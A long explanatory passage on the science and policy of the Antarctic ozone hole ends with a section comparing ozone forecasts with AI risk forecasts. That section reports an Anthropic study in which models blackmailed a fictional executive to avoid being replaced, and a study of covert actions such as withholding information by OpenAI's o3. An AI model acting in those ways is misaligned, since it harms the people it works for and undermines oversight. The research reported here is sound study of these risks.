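Laboratory work could establish only that the mechanism was possible, so researchers needed measurements inside the vortex to find out whether it was operating. In the southern springs of 1986 and 1987, teams at McMurdo, a US station at 78°S, measured ozone from the ground and by balloon and compared the results with satellite data. In September 1987, four independent methods all showed ozone falling by about 1% a day, which ruled out an instrument fault.

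Researchers used a ground-based receiver to measure microwaves emitted by ClO and calculated how its concentration varied with height. They found one peak near 40 kilometres, where gas-phase models predicted it, and another near 20 kilometres, which nobody had seen at other latitudes. The original forecast had predicted only the upper peak. Spectrometers also detected 50 to 100 times as much OClO as gas-phase chemistry could explain. The OClO declined during September and disappeared in early October, roughly when the ozone loss ended.

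HCl provided a particularly good check because the scientists could compare it with hydrogen fluoride (HF). Both gases form when CFCs break down, and sinking air should bring more of both into the lower stratosphere. Inside the vortex, HF increased but HCl fell sharply. The ratio of HCl to HF was about 4 at low latitudes and less than 1 inside the vortex. Air movement could not easily remove one gas and leave the other, so most of the HCl in the lower stratosphere must have reacted.

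In 1987, filters on the aircraft collected a lot of nitrate from cloud particles but no detectable chloride, so the particles held at most about 6% of the available chlorine. The clouds had converted most of the chlorine into active forms while storing very little of it. Hudson's panel had overlooked this possibility in 1977.

The most direct evidence came from NASA's ER-2, a high-altitude research aircraft that made ten flights into the vortex from Punta Arenas in southern Chile between 23 August and 22 September 1987. According to Anderson's *Free Radicals in the Earth's Atmosphere*, the aircraft flew south at about 20 kilometres to 72°S, dived to about 14 kilometres, climbed again and returned. Its ClO instrument mixed nitric oxide into the incoming air to turn ClO into chlorine atoms, then detected the light these atoms gave off under an ultraviolet lamp. The instrument could detect a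 tenth of a part per trillion and responded in about a quarter of a second.

On 23 August ClO inside the vortex was already about 100 times as high as over Punta Arenas, but ozone was still close to normal. By 16 September ozone had dropped sharply in the same region. *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) gives an ozone loss of only about 15% at 18 kilometres in mid to late August. By late September 75% of the ozone had gone from the region of high ClO, where ClO concentrations reached 500 times normal.

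The order of events makes this evidence strong. In August, the ClO difference across the vortex edge was already large, but the ozone difference was small. Over the following weeks, ozone disappeared from the air that contained the ClO. A single flight in September would have found only high ClO and low ozone on one side of the edge and the opposite on the other. The vortex might have produced that pattern by keeping two different kinds of air apart, and Anderson accepts that the pattern proved nothing by itself.

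Anderson and colleagues concluded that the loss would not have happened without CFCs. *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, a news report on a later meeting of the expedition's scientists in Colorado, also describes the data as leaving "no doubt" that CFCs were primarily responsible. Natural sources could not supply enough chlorine, because methyl chloride, the only significant natural source, accounted for just 0.6–0.7 parts per billion.

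### How closely the calculations matched

Chemists also used the data to calculate ozone loss from the measured ClO and compare it with the observed loss. *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, a later review in Science, lists this comparison as one of three lines of evidence implicating CFCs, along with the high ClO and its relation to falling ozone.

The comparison was good but left some questions open. Anderson estimated that ClO destroyed about 5 million ozone molecules per cubic centimetre per second at midday, roughly four times the result of the calculation above. That calculation is sensitive to its inputs, and laboratory values of the rate constant vary by about a factor of two. Doubling the constant and raising ClO from 1 to 1.2 parts per billion increases the result to 3.5 million, and bromine adds to that.

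The same uncertainty in the rate constant led to a disagreement in 1989. The ozone loss calculated from the flight data broadly matched the observed loss with an older, faster rate for dimer formation, but fell about 35% short with new measurements by Sander and colleagues. Anderson's group suggested that a further reaction between ClO and ozone might be missing. Jones and colleagues instead followed the air as it moved around the vortex, and found the observed loss consistent with known reactions even at the slower rate. Air does not circle the pole at a fixed latitude, so the sunlight it receives over a day can differ considerably from the sunlight where the aircraft samples it.

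Estimates of each cycle's share differed too. Jones and colleagues calculated that ozone loss reached nearly 2% a day in early September 1987, with 71% from the dimer cycle, 17% from the reaction of ClO with HO₂ and 12% from bromine. The HOCl measurement implied a much smaller share for HO₂, but that estimate was rough and based on the whole column. By 1991 Hamill and Toon attributed most of the loss outside the dimer cycle to bromine.

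Modellers had more trouble explaining the hole's growth since the 1970s. Ko and colleagues could reproduce the 1987 loss from the measured ClO, but the known increase in CFCs did not fully account for the trend. Grose and colleagues suggest that the hole partly reinforces itself, because air with less ozone absorbs less sunlight and stays colder in spring, so its clouds last longer. They nevertheless consider the evidence conclusive that chlorine and bromine were destroying a substantial amount of ozone, mainly through the dimer.

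### The 2007 dispute over the dimer

Twenty years after Molina and Molina's proposal, a laboratory measurement appeared to undermine it. The cycle depends on how fast sunlight splits the dimer. Ozone blocks most light with wavelengths below 300 nanometres, so the splitting depends on the dimer's weak absorption of longer wavelengths. Chemists had found this absorption hard to measure because they could not make a pure sample. The gases they used to produce the dimer, and some by-products, absorb the same light, so they had to subtract that absorption from the total. By 2007 their published results at 350 nanometres already differed by a factor of about two.

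Pope, Hansen and colleagues (2007), in *Ultraviolet Absorption Spectrum of Chlorine Peroxide, ClOOCl*, tried to reduce the problem by trapping the dimer at about −125 °C, pumping away most of the impurities, and then letting the dimer evaporate. Some Cl₂ remained, so they subtracted its absorption from the measured spectrum. The resulting spectrum showed less than a tenth of the accepted absorption at 350 nanometres.

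In *Ozone hole paradigm is challenged by a new laboratory measurement*, Pope compared the resulting splitting rate with three earlier estimates, which were 3.5, 6.2 and 8.9 times higher. With the new rate, several models gave far too little ozone loss, and modellers could not plausibly make up the difference by adjusting other quantities. If the new value was correct, the accepted list of reactions was incomplete.

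The measurement would not have ruled out chlorine as the cause, however, because the high ClO, the missing HCl and the disappearance of ozone where ClO was abundant did not depend on the dimer's spectrum. It called into question only the last stage of the mechanism, in which ClO destroys the ozone.

Field data offered a way to test that stage. In steady sunlight, the dimer forms about as fast as light splits it:

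k[ClO]² = J[ClOOCl], so [ClOOCl]/[ClO]² = k/J

Here k is the rate constant for forming the dimer and J is the rate at which light splits it. If J were six times lower, the air should contain six times as much dimer for the same amount of ClO. Scientists had measured both gases in the stratosphere, and the results were more consistent with a high J. Lin, Chen and Lee (2011), in *UV Photolysis of ClOOCl and the Ozone Hole*, note that the WMO had reported signs in 2006, before the dispute, that the dimer cycle was more efficient than models assumed. But the atmospheric measurements give only the ratio k/J, so an error in k could produce the same result as an error in J. Settling the matter required better laboratory measurements.

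Von Hobe and colleagues trapped the dimer in solid neon at 4–6 K and checked its purity separately. *The UV/Vis absorption spectrum of matrix-isolated dichlorine peroxide, ClOOCl* (2009) reports a spectrum that agrees with Pope's below 290 nanometres but shows substantially stronger absorption at the longer wavelengths that matter for ozone. Scattered light limited the accuracy at those longer wavelengths, and the sample was far colder than the stratosphere, so the experiment cast doubt on the low value but did not provide a precise replacement.

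Lin's group in Taiwan avoided the subtraction altogether. The experimenters sent a beam of molecules through a laser pulse and into a mass spectrometer set to count only molecules with the dimer's mass. Cl₂ has a different mass, so it did not affect the count. The fraction of dimers that disappeared gave the absorption:

ln(N₀/N) = Iσ

N₀ is the number of dimers counted without the laser, N is the number counted with it, I is the number of photons per unit area, and σ is the absorption cross-section, a measure of how readily a molecule absorbs light. The formula assumes that every dimer that absorbs a photon breaks apart, which happens within about a trillionth of a second. The group could cancel out most of the uncertainty in I by repeating the measurement with a molecule of known cross-section, such as Cl₂.

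*UV Absorption Cross Sections of ClOOCl Are Consistent with Ozone Degradation Models* reported the first results, at wavelengths of 308 and 351 nanometres. They supported the highest earlier estimates of the splitting rate, which also agreed best with the field data. Lin and colleagues conclude that Pope's team had subtracted too much for Cl₂. According to their cross-sections, the dimer absorbs about three times as strongly as Cl₂ at 308 nanometres but only about two-thirds as strongly at 352 nanometres. A modest overestimate of the remaining Cl₂ could therefore hide much of the dimer's absorption in the wavelength range that mattered.

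Later work by the same group did slightly lower the estimate of the cycle's efficiency. When light splits a dimer, it sometimes produces two ClO molecules instead of two chlorine atoms, and no ozone is destroyed. The group estimated the yield of chlorine atoms at 81–87% of the maximum, depending on the wavelength. This correction was less than a fifth, whereas the 2007 measurement had cut the same quantity several-fold.

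## Correcting the forecasts and acting on them

By 1989 chemists could explain most of the ozone hole, but the models used for global forecasts still lacked reactions on particles. Modellers added some of these reactions in time for the international assessment of 1991, and the forecasts changed even far from the poles. The calculated ozone loss from CFCs grew, while that from supersonic aircraft fell almost to zero. Governments had already agreed to cut CFC production, relying on forecasts that lacked this chemistry.

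### Reactions on the sulphate haze

Outside the polar regions, the particles that matter most are the sulphuric acid droplets that Hudson's panel had considered in 1977. For the 1991 assessment, Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues compared two-dimensional models run with three versions of the chemistry in *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*. The first version had only gas reactions. The second added the reactions of dinitrogen pentoxide (N₂O₅) and chlorine nitrate with water in the droplets. The third, used in three of the models, also included a simplified treatment of polar clouds.

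The modellers took the reaction probability γ from laboratory work. For N₂O₅ they used 0.1, which is 200 times the level at which the 1985 chemistry panel had thought this reaction would start to matter. For chlorine nitrate they used a formula that depends steeply on temperature:

γ = 0.006 exp[−0.15(T − 200)]

With the droplet surface area they assumed for clean air at 20 kilometres over northern middle latitudes, an N₂O₅ molecule would react after about three and a half days on average. A chlorine nitrate molecule would take two months at 200 K and more than three years at 220 K. So at ordinary mid-latitude temperatures, the haze acts mainly on nitrogen oxides.

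The table gives the percentage of column ozone lost between 1980 and 1990, as measured by satellite and as calculated with each version.

| Latitude and months | Satellite | Gas reactions only | With sulphate haze | With haze and polar clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°N, January–March | 6–8 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–7 |
| 60°N, July–September | 3–4 | 1 | 3 | 3–4 |
| 30°N, January–March | 4–5 | 1 | 2–3 | 2 |
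| 30°N, July–September | 1–2 | under 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

The haze reactions accounted for most of the summer loss but only about half of the winter loss. Models that included these reactions also produced substantial losses in the lower stratosphere, as observed, whereas older models had calculated little change or even a small gain there.

Adding polar clouds brought the models closer to the observed winter loss at 60°N but not at 30°N. Prather and colleagues regarded these versions as unfinished. They thought the problem might be too hard to solve in a two-dimensional model, because it averages around each circle of latitude and the clouds and the vortex are lopsided. Near 60°S in winter and spring, the observed losses were still far larger than the haze models predicted.

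Quadrupling the surface area of the haze droplets changed the decade's calculated ozone loss by only about half a percentage point. This is partly because N₂O₅ forms slowly, at night, so adding droplets soon does little to increase the amount converted. With a measured γ, a modeller in the early 1980s could therefore have made a useful estimate from a rough figure for the surface area.

Johnston also notes that the observed global loss exceeded what models calculated even after they included surface reactions. Missing chlorine chemistry may not explain the whole gap, because the 1991 models also left out any shift in the circulation and other human influences such as aircraft exhaust. Prather and colleagues warned against calibrating chlorine's effect to the observed trend without first ruling these out.

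### Why the two forecasts moved in opposite directions

In a gas-phase model, N₂O₅ is a brief overnight store. It forms from NO₂ after dark, and sunlight breaks it up and returns the NO₂. On the haze it becomes nitric acid instead, which gives its nitrogen back much more slowly. The lower stratosphere therefore contains less NO₂ than the old models calculated, with several consequences:

- The nitrogen cycle destroys less ozone.
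- ClO finds less NO₂ to combine with, so more chlorine stays active.
- Less NO₂ is available to remove OH, and sunlight makes some additional OH by splitting the extra nitric acid. OH destroys ozone itself and also frees chlorine from HCl.

Chlorine from CFCs does more damage in such air because there is less nitrogen to lock it up. That raised the CFC forecast.

Aircraft exhaust adds nitric oxide to the same air. The haze turns much of the added nitrogen into nitric acid. The rest still destroys ozone through the nitrogen cycle, but it also ties up ClO and hydrogen radicals, which cause more of the natural and man-made ozone loss than modellers had thought. The exhaust therefore both causes and prevents ozone loss, and the two effects nearly cancel.

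How close depends on the aircraft. Johnston gives the average results of seven modelling groups whose models included surface reactions. The emission index is the grams of nitrogen oxides an engine produces per kilogram of fuel.

| Cruising speed | Index of 5 | Index of 15 | Index of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 1.6 | +0.1% | +0.2% | |
| Mach 2.4 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −2.4% |
| Mach 3.2 | −0.7% | −2.3% | |

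Faster aircraft fly higher, where the nitrogen cycle is stronger, so the same exhaust destroys more ozone. At Mach 2.4, tripling the emission index from 15 to 45 multiplies the loss by six. Engineers in 1989 expected the efficient engines of the 1990s to have an index of 30 to 60. NASA set a target of 5, so the reassuring forecast was for an engine that nobody had yet built.

In its final assessment, in 1998, NASA estimated that 500 aircraft flying at Mach 2.4 with an index of 5 would reduce ozone in the Northern Hemisphere by 0.4%. The likely range was from a 2.5% loss to a 0.5% gain. Johnston, who had raised the alarm in 1971, accepted the finding for that design.

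Leaving out surface reactions was therefore neither cautious nor alarmist, and without knowing the chemistry, nobody could have known whether it would raise or lower either forecast.

### The original forecast, part by part

The table compares the gas-phase forecasts with what happened.

| Part of the forecast | Gas-phase models | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Near 40 km | Largest proportional loss | About 10% by the late 1990s, roughly as predicted |
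| Near 20 km, middle latitudes | Little change or a small gain | Substantial loss |
| Global column | 5–8% eventually, with about 8 parts per billion of chlorine | About 5% in the early 1990s, with less than half as much chlorine |
| Antarctic column in spring | 2–3% at the pole by 1985 | About 30% by 1984, and more than half in the 1990s |

The forecast in the first row was a success. The rate constants for the cycle that operates at that height are well measured, and reactions on surfaces hardly matter there. Even so, the 1991 models calculated a loss of 7–16% near 44 kilometres at 45°N for the 1980s alone, more than was observed. Modellers' 1985 forecast of an eventual 60–80% loss remains untested because governments stopped the emissions.

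The global column is the row most likely to mislead, because the 5% loss and the forecast of 5–8% are for different amounts of chlorine. The forecast was for an atmosphere with more than twice as much chlorine, perhaps a century later, and much of the actual loss occurred at a different height than forecast. For the chlorine actually present, gas-phase models calculated a loss of only about 1–2% at northern middle latitudes over the 1980s. Some of the loss in the early 1990s also followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which increased the droplet surface area many times over.

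For Antarctica the models had the right culprit and very little else.

### Restrictions and the case for waiting

The first restrictions came when the official best estimate of ozone loss was about 7%, with a range of 2% to 20%. In 1978 US agencies banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. US regulators did not have to choose a value within the range, because even a 2% loss was arguably worth the effort of replacing the propellants. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon gases or simple pumps, and many customers had already stopped buying the old cans.

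CFC use in refrigerators, insulating foams and electronics cleaning was harder to restrict because there was no cheap substitute. In October 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a limit on total CFC production, when the National Research Council was forecasting 16.5% ozone depletion. Revised reaction rates soon cut the forecast to 5–9% and then to 2–4%. The proposal was never adopted, partly because the lower forecasts removed much of the pressure for it and partly because the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, disliked new regulation in general. Ozone over Halley Bay was falling steeply during these years.

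Manufacturers had a reasonable case for waiting, and it grew stronger in the early 1980s. They pointed out that nobody had measured any global loss of ozone, and that the forecast had halved, doubled and fallen again within a few years. They argued that even if the theory was right, a few more years of emissions would add only slightly to the eventual loss, and waiting would allow time to improve the science and develop safer substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful.

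The manufacturers were right that the forecast was unreliable, but they were wrong to find that reassuring, because the true loss could as easily be larger. The absence of a measured global loss was also weak evidence against depletion, since the expected change was too small for the instruments of the time to detect. A short delay does little harm only if it happens once. Each year of waiting added gas that would remain in the air for decades, and the manufacturers could make the same argument again the next year.

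International talks moved slowly too. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other governments to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had done. The European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity, and its own producers were well below that ceiling. On 22 March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not limit any chemical. They also agreed to keep negotiating controls. The British paper on Antarctica came out less than two months later.

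### The Montreal Protocol and the ozone hole

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required industrial countries to cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries had ten more years. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, and required the parties to review the controls regularly using new scientific assessments.

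The ER-2 was still flying from Chile that month, so the negotiators did not have its results. They had three competing explanations of the hole, and the models could not reproduce it.

Participants and scholars disagree about how much the hole influenced the talks. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the hole did not drive the agreement. Scientists could not yet say what had caused it, so the delegates worked from the global models. At a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, modellers compared their results for different levels of emissions and agreed that continued growth in emissions would eventually cause serious depletion. The political scientist Karen Litfin answers that the delegates could leave the hole out of the formal discussion and still be thinking about it. In Litfin's account, news of a large, unexplained loss made forecasts of gradual depletion less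 comforting and precaution easier to defend.

The terms of the treaty support Benedick on one point. A delegate who blamed the hole on CFCs and wanted to close it should have asked for much more than a 50% cut. Prather and colleagues' figures for 1985 make it possible to compare emissions with the amount that sunlight was destroying. Dividing the mass of each gas in the air by its lifetime gives the yearly destruction:

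| | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| In the air in 1985 (thousand tonnes) | 5,150 | 7,790 |
| Lifetime (years) | 55 | 116 |
| Destroyed per year (thousand tonnes) | 94 | 67 |
| Emitted per year (thousand tonnes) | 360 | 450 |
| Cut needed to stop the increase | 74% | 85% |

With emissions at half their 1985 level, CFC-11 would still have entered the air almost twice as fast as sunlight removed it, and CFC-12 more than three times as fast. Chlorine levels, already high enough to produce an Antarctic ozone hole every spring, would have kept rising. The 50% cut makes sense as a compromise over the slow global depletion that the models forecast.

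Timing is better evidence for Litfin's view. Countries that had been deadlocked in early 1985 agreed on binding cuts within two and a half years, although the official forecasts had hardly changed. But American manufacturers had also come to accept some form of international limit in 1986, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone. The hole probably helped bring about an agreement without determining its terms.

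The science affected policy more directly after the treaty. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes, mostly in winter, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Prather and colleagues estimated that the London terms alone had lowered the expected peak of chlorine by almost 1 part per billion. Because the treaty provided for regular review, governments did not need the right forecast in 1987, as long as they were willing to tighten the limits as forecasts improved.

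### Recovery since 2000

Chlorine and bromine in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. According to WMO, their excess over the level before the ozone hole appeared has since fallen by about a third. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of whether ozone is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, on 29 September, about 37 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually large and strong polar vortex, which atmospheric waves from below were too weak to disturb in August and September. The hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the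 season. Paul Newman, a NASA ozone scientist, estimates that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if halogens had still been at their 2000 levels.

In 2025 Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues dealt with this variability by examining ozone changes by height and month instead of as a single total. They used climate models to calculate the pattern of increases that falling halogens should cause, then compared it with satellite measurements since 2005. The measured pattern matched, and the models' natural variability was very unlikely to produce such a match by itself. This is much stronger evidence than a small hole, because a run of mild winters could shrink the hole without reproducing the pattern.

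The expected date of recovery has nevertheless moved. Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels*, looked at when successive assessments expected chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes to return to their 1980 level, with each weighted by its power to destroy ozone. The 2006 assessment gave 2049 and the 2022 assessment gave 2066, so the date receded by 17 years in 16. (The Antarctic ozone layer has the same expected recovery date, but that is a separate forecast.)

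A change in the formula explains about four of the 17 years. For the rest, Lickley and colleagues find that

- better estimates of the gases still held in old equipment and foams, and of how they leak out, added about 4 years;
- longer estimated lifetimes for some gases added about 3.5;
- emissions of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent and raw material, that were higher than expected added about 3;
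- revised measurements of past concentrations added about 1.

The lifetimes depend mainly on how fast sunlight in the stratosphere breaks the gases down. The other corrections concern how much gas is in storage or in the air, and none of the four involves the reactions that destroy ozone. In 2018 researchers found that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than before, and they attributed much of the slowdown to new, unreported production in eastern Asia.

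The protocol exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on reasoning much like a screening argument. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption assumed factories would release only 0.5% of the amount produced and that production would decline. Both assumptions proved wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

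Only air measurements can reveal unreported emissions. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

### Smoke in the stratosphere

Surface chemistry produced another surprise in 2020. Bushfires in Australia had sent roughly a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere around the start of the year. Over the following months, satellites recorded unusually low HCl and high chlorine nitrate across the southern middle latitudes. The air was too warm for polar clouds to form or for the known reactions on sulphate droplets to convert so much chlorine.

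Solomon and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. HCl barely dissolves in warm sulphuric acid, which was one reason Hudson's panel had set it aside in 1977, but it dissolves much more readily in some of the partly oxidised organic compounds that smoke particles also contain. Once dissolved, it can react with other chlorine compounds and release active chlorine at temperatures where the ordinary haze releases little. A model with this chemistry reproduced the changes in HCl, chlorine nitrate and HOCl fairly well. It gave a loss of 3–5% of column ozone at southern middle latitudes in 2020 and a somewhat larger Antarctic hole, but it did not explain why that year's hole lasted so long.

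The model's agreement with measurements of several gases at once is good evidence for the explanation, as similar agreement was for polar clouds in 1986. It also has a familiar weakness, because the model took its solubility from experiments on simpler organic liquids, not on aged smoke at stratospheric temperatures. If the explanation holds, more frequent large fires could slow the ozone layer's recovery for as long as the chlorine remains.

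WMO and the UN Environment Programme have published the executive summary of their next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the assessment's subjects, which include the effect on ozone of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by adding reflective particles to the stratosphere. Forecasting that effect will again require reaction probabilities on particles, but this time the probabilities will be needed before anyone has added the particles.

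## How far AI risk forecasts resemble the ozone forecasts

People who forecast serious harm from AI have to estimate damage that nobody has yet observed, as Molina and Rowland did in 1974. Many reason from mechanisms that researchers have demonstrated or measured one at a time. Separate experiments might find that an AI system sometimes pursues a goal its developers did not intend, that it sometimes hides what it is doing, and that it can complete long technical tasks without help. The forecaster then argues that a widely used system with all of these properties could do serious harm before its operators noticed.

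In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) defines a threat model as a systematic study of how particular mechanisms could lead from AI to catastrophe. Experiments can test the mechanisms, but the claim that they could lead to catastrophe usually rests on argument.

### Experiments on the separate steps

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether AI models would cause harm in pursuit of a goal. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent blackmail messages in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in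 80%. The researchers knew of no such case in real use.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information the user needed, across 26 tests. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of runs. After the model was trained to reason about a written rule against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%.

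For dangerous capabilities, forecasters often rely on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives the same tasks to AI agents and to skilled people, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

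Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

### Joining the steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turned capability results into estimates of damage. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model,

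expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so its probability is a product:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Each s is a step, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. B is the hardest task the attacker's AI can complete on a hacking benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The vertical bar means "given", so each step's probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step.

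The team first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using case studies and data on past attacks. It then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors in one model, of ransomware attacks on small businesses, would change with an AI of a given ability. Filling in all nine models would have taken thousands of estimates, so the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer for all nine as five different experts. Monte Carlo runs then combined the ranges, much as they had for ozone.

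In seven of the nine models, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The ranges mostly widened as the assumed capability rose. In the ransomware model, the increase in damage calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase calculated from the AI's. The expected damage fell in the other two models. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the AI gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed a long tail of large values and lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and say the results should not be read as a forecast.

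If a hypothetical attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives the attack an 11% chance of success. Raising every step to 90% brings this to 35%, so modest help at each step more than triples the success rate. The result also depends heavily on which steps are listed. If AI let the attacker skip five of the ten, the success rate would rise from 11% to 33% without any step becoming easier. Widening the error range on the ten listed steps is a poor way to allow for that possibility.

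Bales combines the parts of a threat model without using numbers. Its three claims are that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment; that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately; and that the total damage could be catastrophic. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve more study, and assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions and that change stays slow enough for people to follow.

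The ozone hole gives some support to the second claim, although Bales does not use it. Neither the dimer cycle nor the surface reactions could have made the hole alone. Someone who assesses harms one at a time could therefore have good reasons to dismiss each and still be wrong about their combined effect. Chemists could calculate how the two ozone processes combined because one produced the ClO that the other consumed. The ozone case shows that strong interactions happen, but it does not make one between disinformation and unemployment more likely, because nobody has a comparable calculation for them.

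### The two cases compared

Murray and colleagues take nuclear power and aviation as precedents for their method, and Bales mentions NASA's planning for failed space missions. In writing on AI governance, the ozone hole usually appears as a warning shot, an event that pushed governments to act. The comparison with reaction kinetics below is this report's own inference from the two records and does not appear in any of these works.

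| Property | Ozone chemistry | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does a laboratory value hold in the field? | Yes for gas reactions, no for reactions on flask walls | Only loosely |
| Does the measured quantity stay fixed? | Yes | No |
| Does an accepted equation combine the parts? | Yes | Only in part |
| Can the subject react to being tested? | No | Yes |
| Does harm appear slowly enough to correct? | Mostly | It depends on the harm |

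Test results for AI carry over to real use much less well than laboratory rate constants carry over to the stratosphere. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Succeeding slightly less than half the time implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours on that work, about a tenth of METR's longest horizon.

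At 80% success the gap looks larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts METR-style estimates at 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. These ratios are less reliable than they look, because Naam derived the METR side from a general index of benchmark scores instead of from METR's own tests of the same models. The two scales may also count hours differently. METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so a task that takes an hour inside OpenAI may count as more than an hour on METR's scale.

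Even with those allowances, the gap is probably real, and METR's newer tests support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Progress has been fastest on work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest to include in a test. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

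Chemists also had laboratory measurements that did not apply to the atmosphere, such as those made on the walls of glass vessels. They solved the problem by measuring reactions on cold ice, because they knew which conditions mattered. AI researchers have many more conditions that might matter, including the wording of the instructions, the tools available, the length of the task and the people involved. They also have no formula like the Arrhenius equation to convert a result from one setting to another.

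The rate constant that Howard and Evenson measured in 1977 is still valid because the reaction never changes. An AI time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, however, grows tenfold in a year, and by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the two to three years between editions of NASA's rate table.

The growth rate has also changed. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. Getting from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours requires 6.2 more doublings, which would take 40 months at that rate or 22 months at the more recent one, and no theory predicts which rate will hold.

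METR's measured trend is fairly robust to uncertainty in the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the recent growth rate this would move the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

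Doubling a rate constant doubles the speed of the reaction at given concentrations, but a doubling is harder to interpret for AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no comparable scale, so nobody can say that one step up a benchmark is as large an improvement as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports this with data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

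CFC emissions are a better counterpart to the time horizon. Assessors could not predict emissions from chemistry, so they held them constant. Similarly, Murray and colleagues fix the AI's benchmark score, in one case at the level AI had reached at the time and in the other at the level where it can do every task. This separates how fast AI will improve from what an AI of a given ability would do. The second question is more like chemistry but is still hard to answer.

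Ozone modellers who disagreed about the mixing coefficient could still use the same continuity equation. The cyberattack models combine the probabilities of an attack's steps with the product rule, which is equally sound as mathematics. Their weak point is the link from the benchmark to each step's probability. Ozone modellers calculated reaction rates from laboratory measurements with the formula rate = k[A][B], while the cyberattack models rely on an expert's opinion about what a solved test problem implies for a real intruder.

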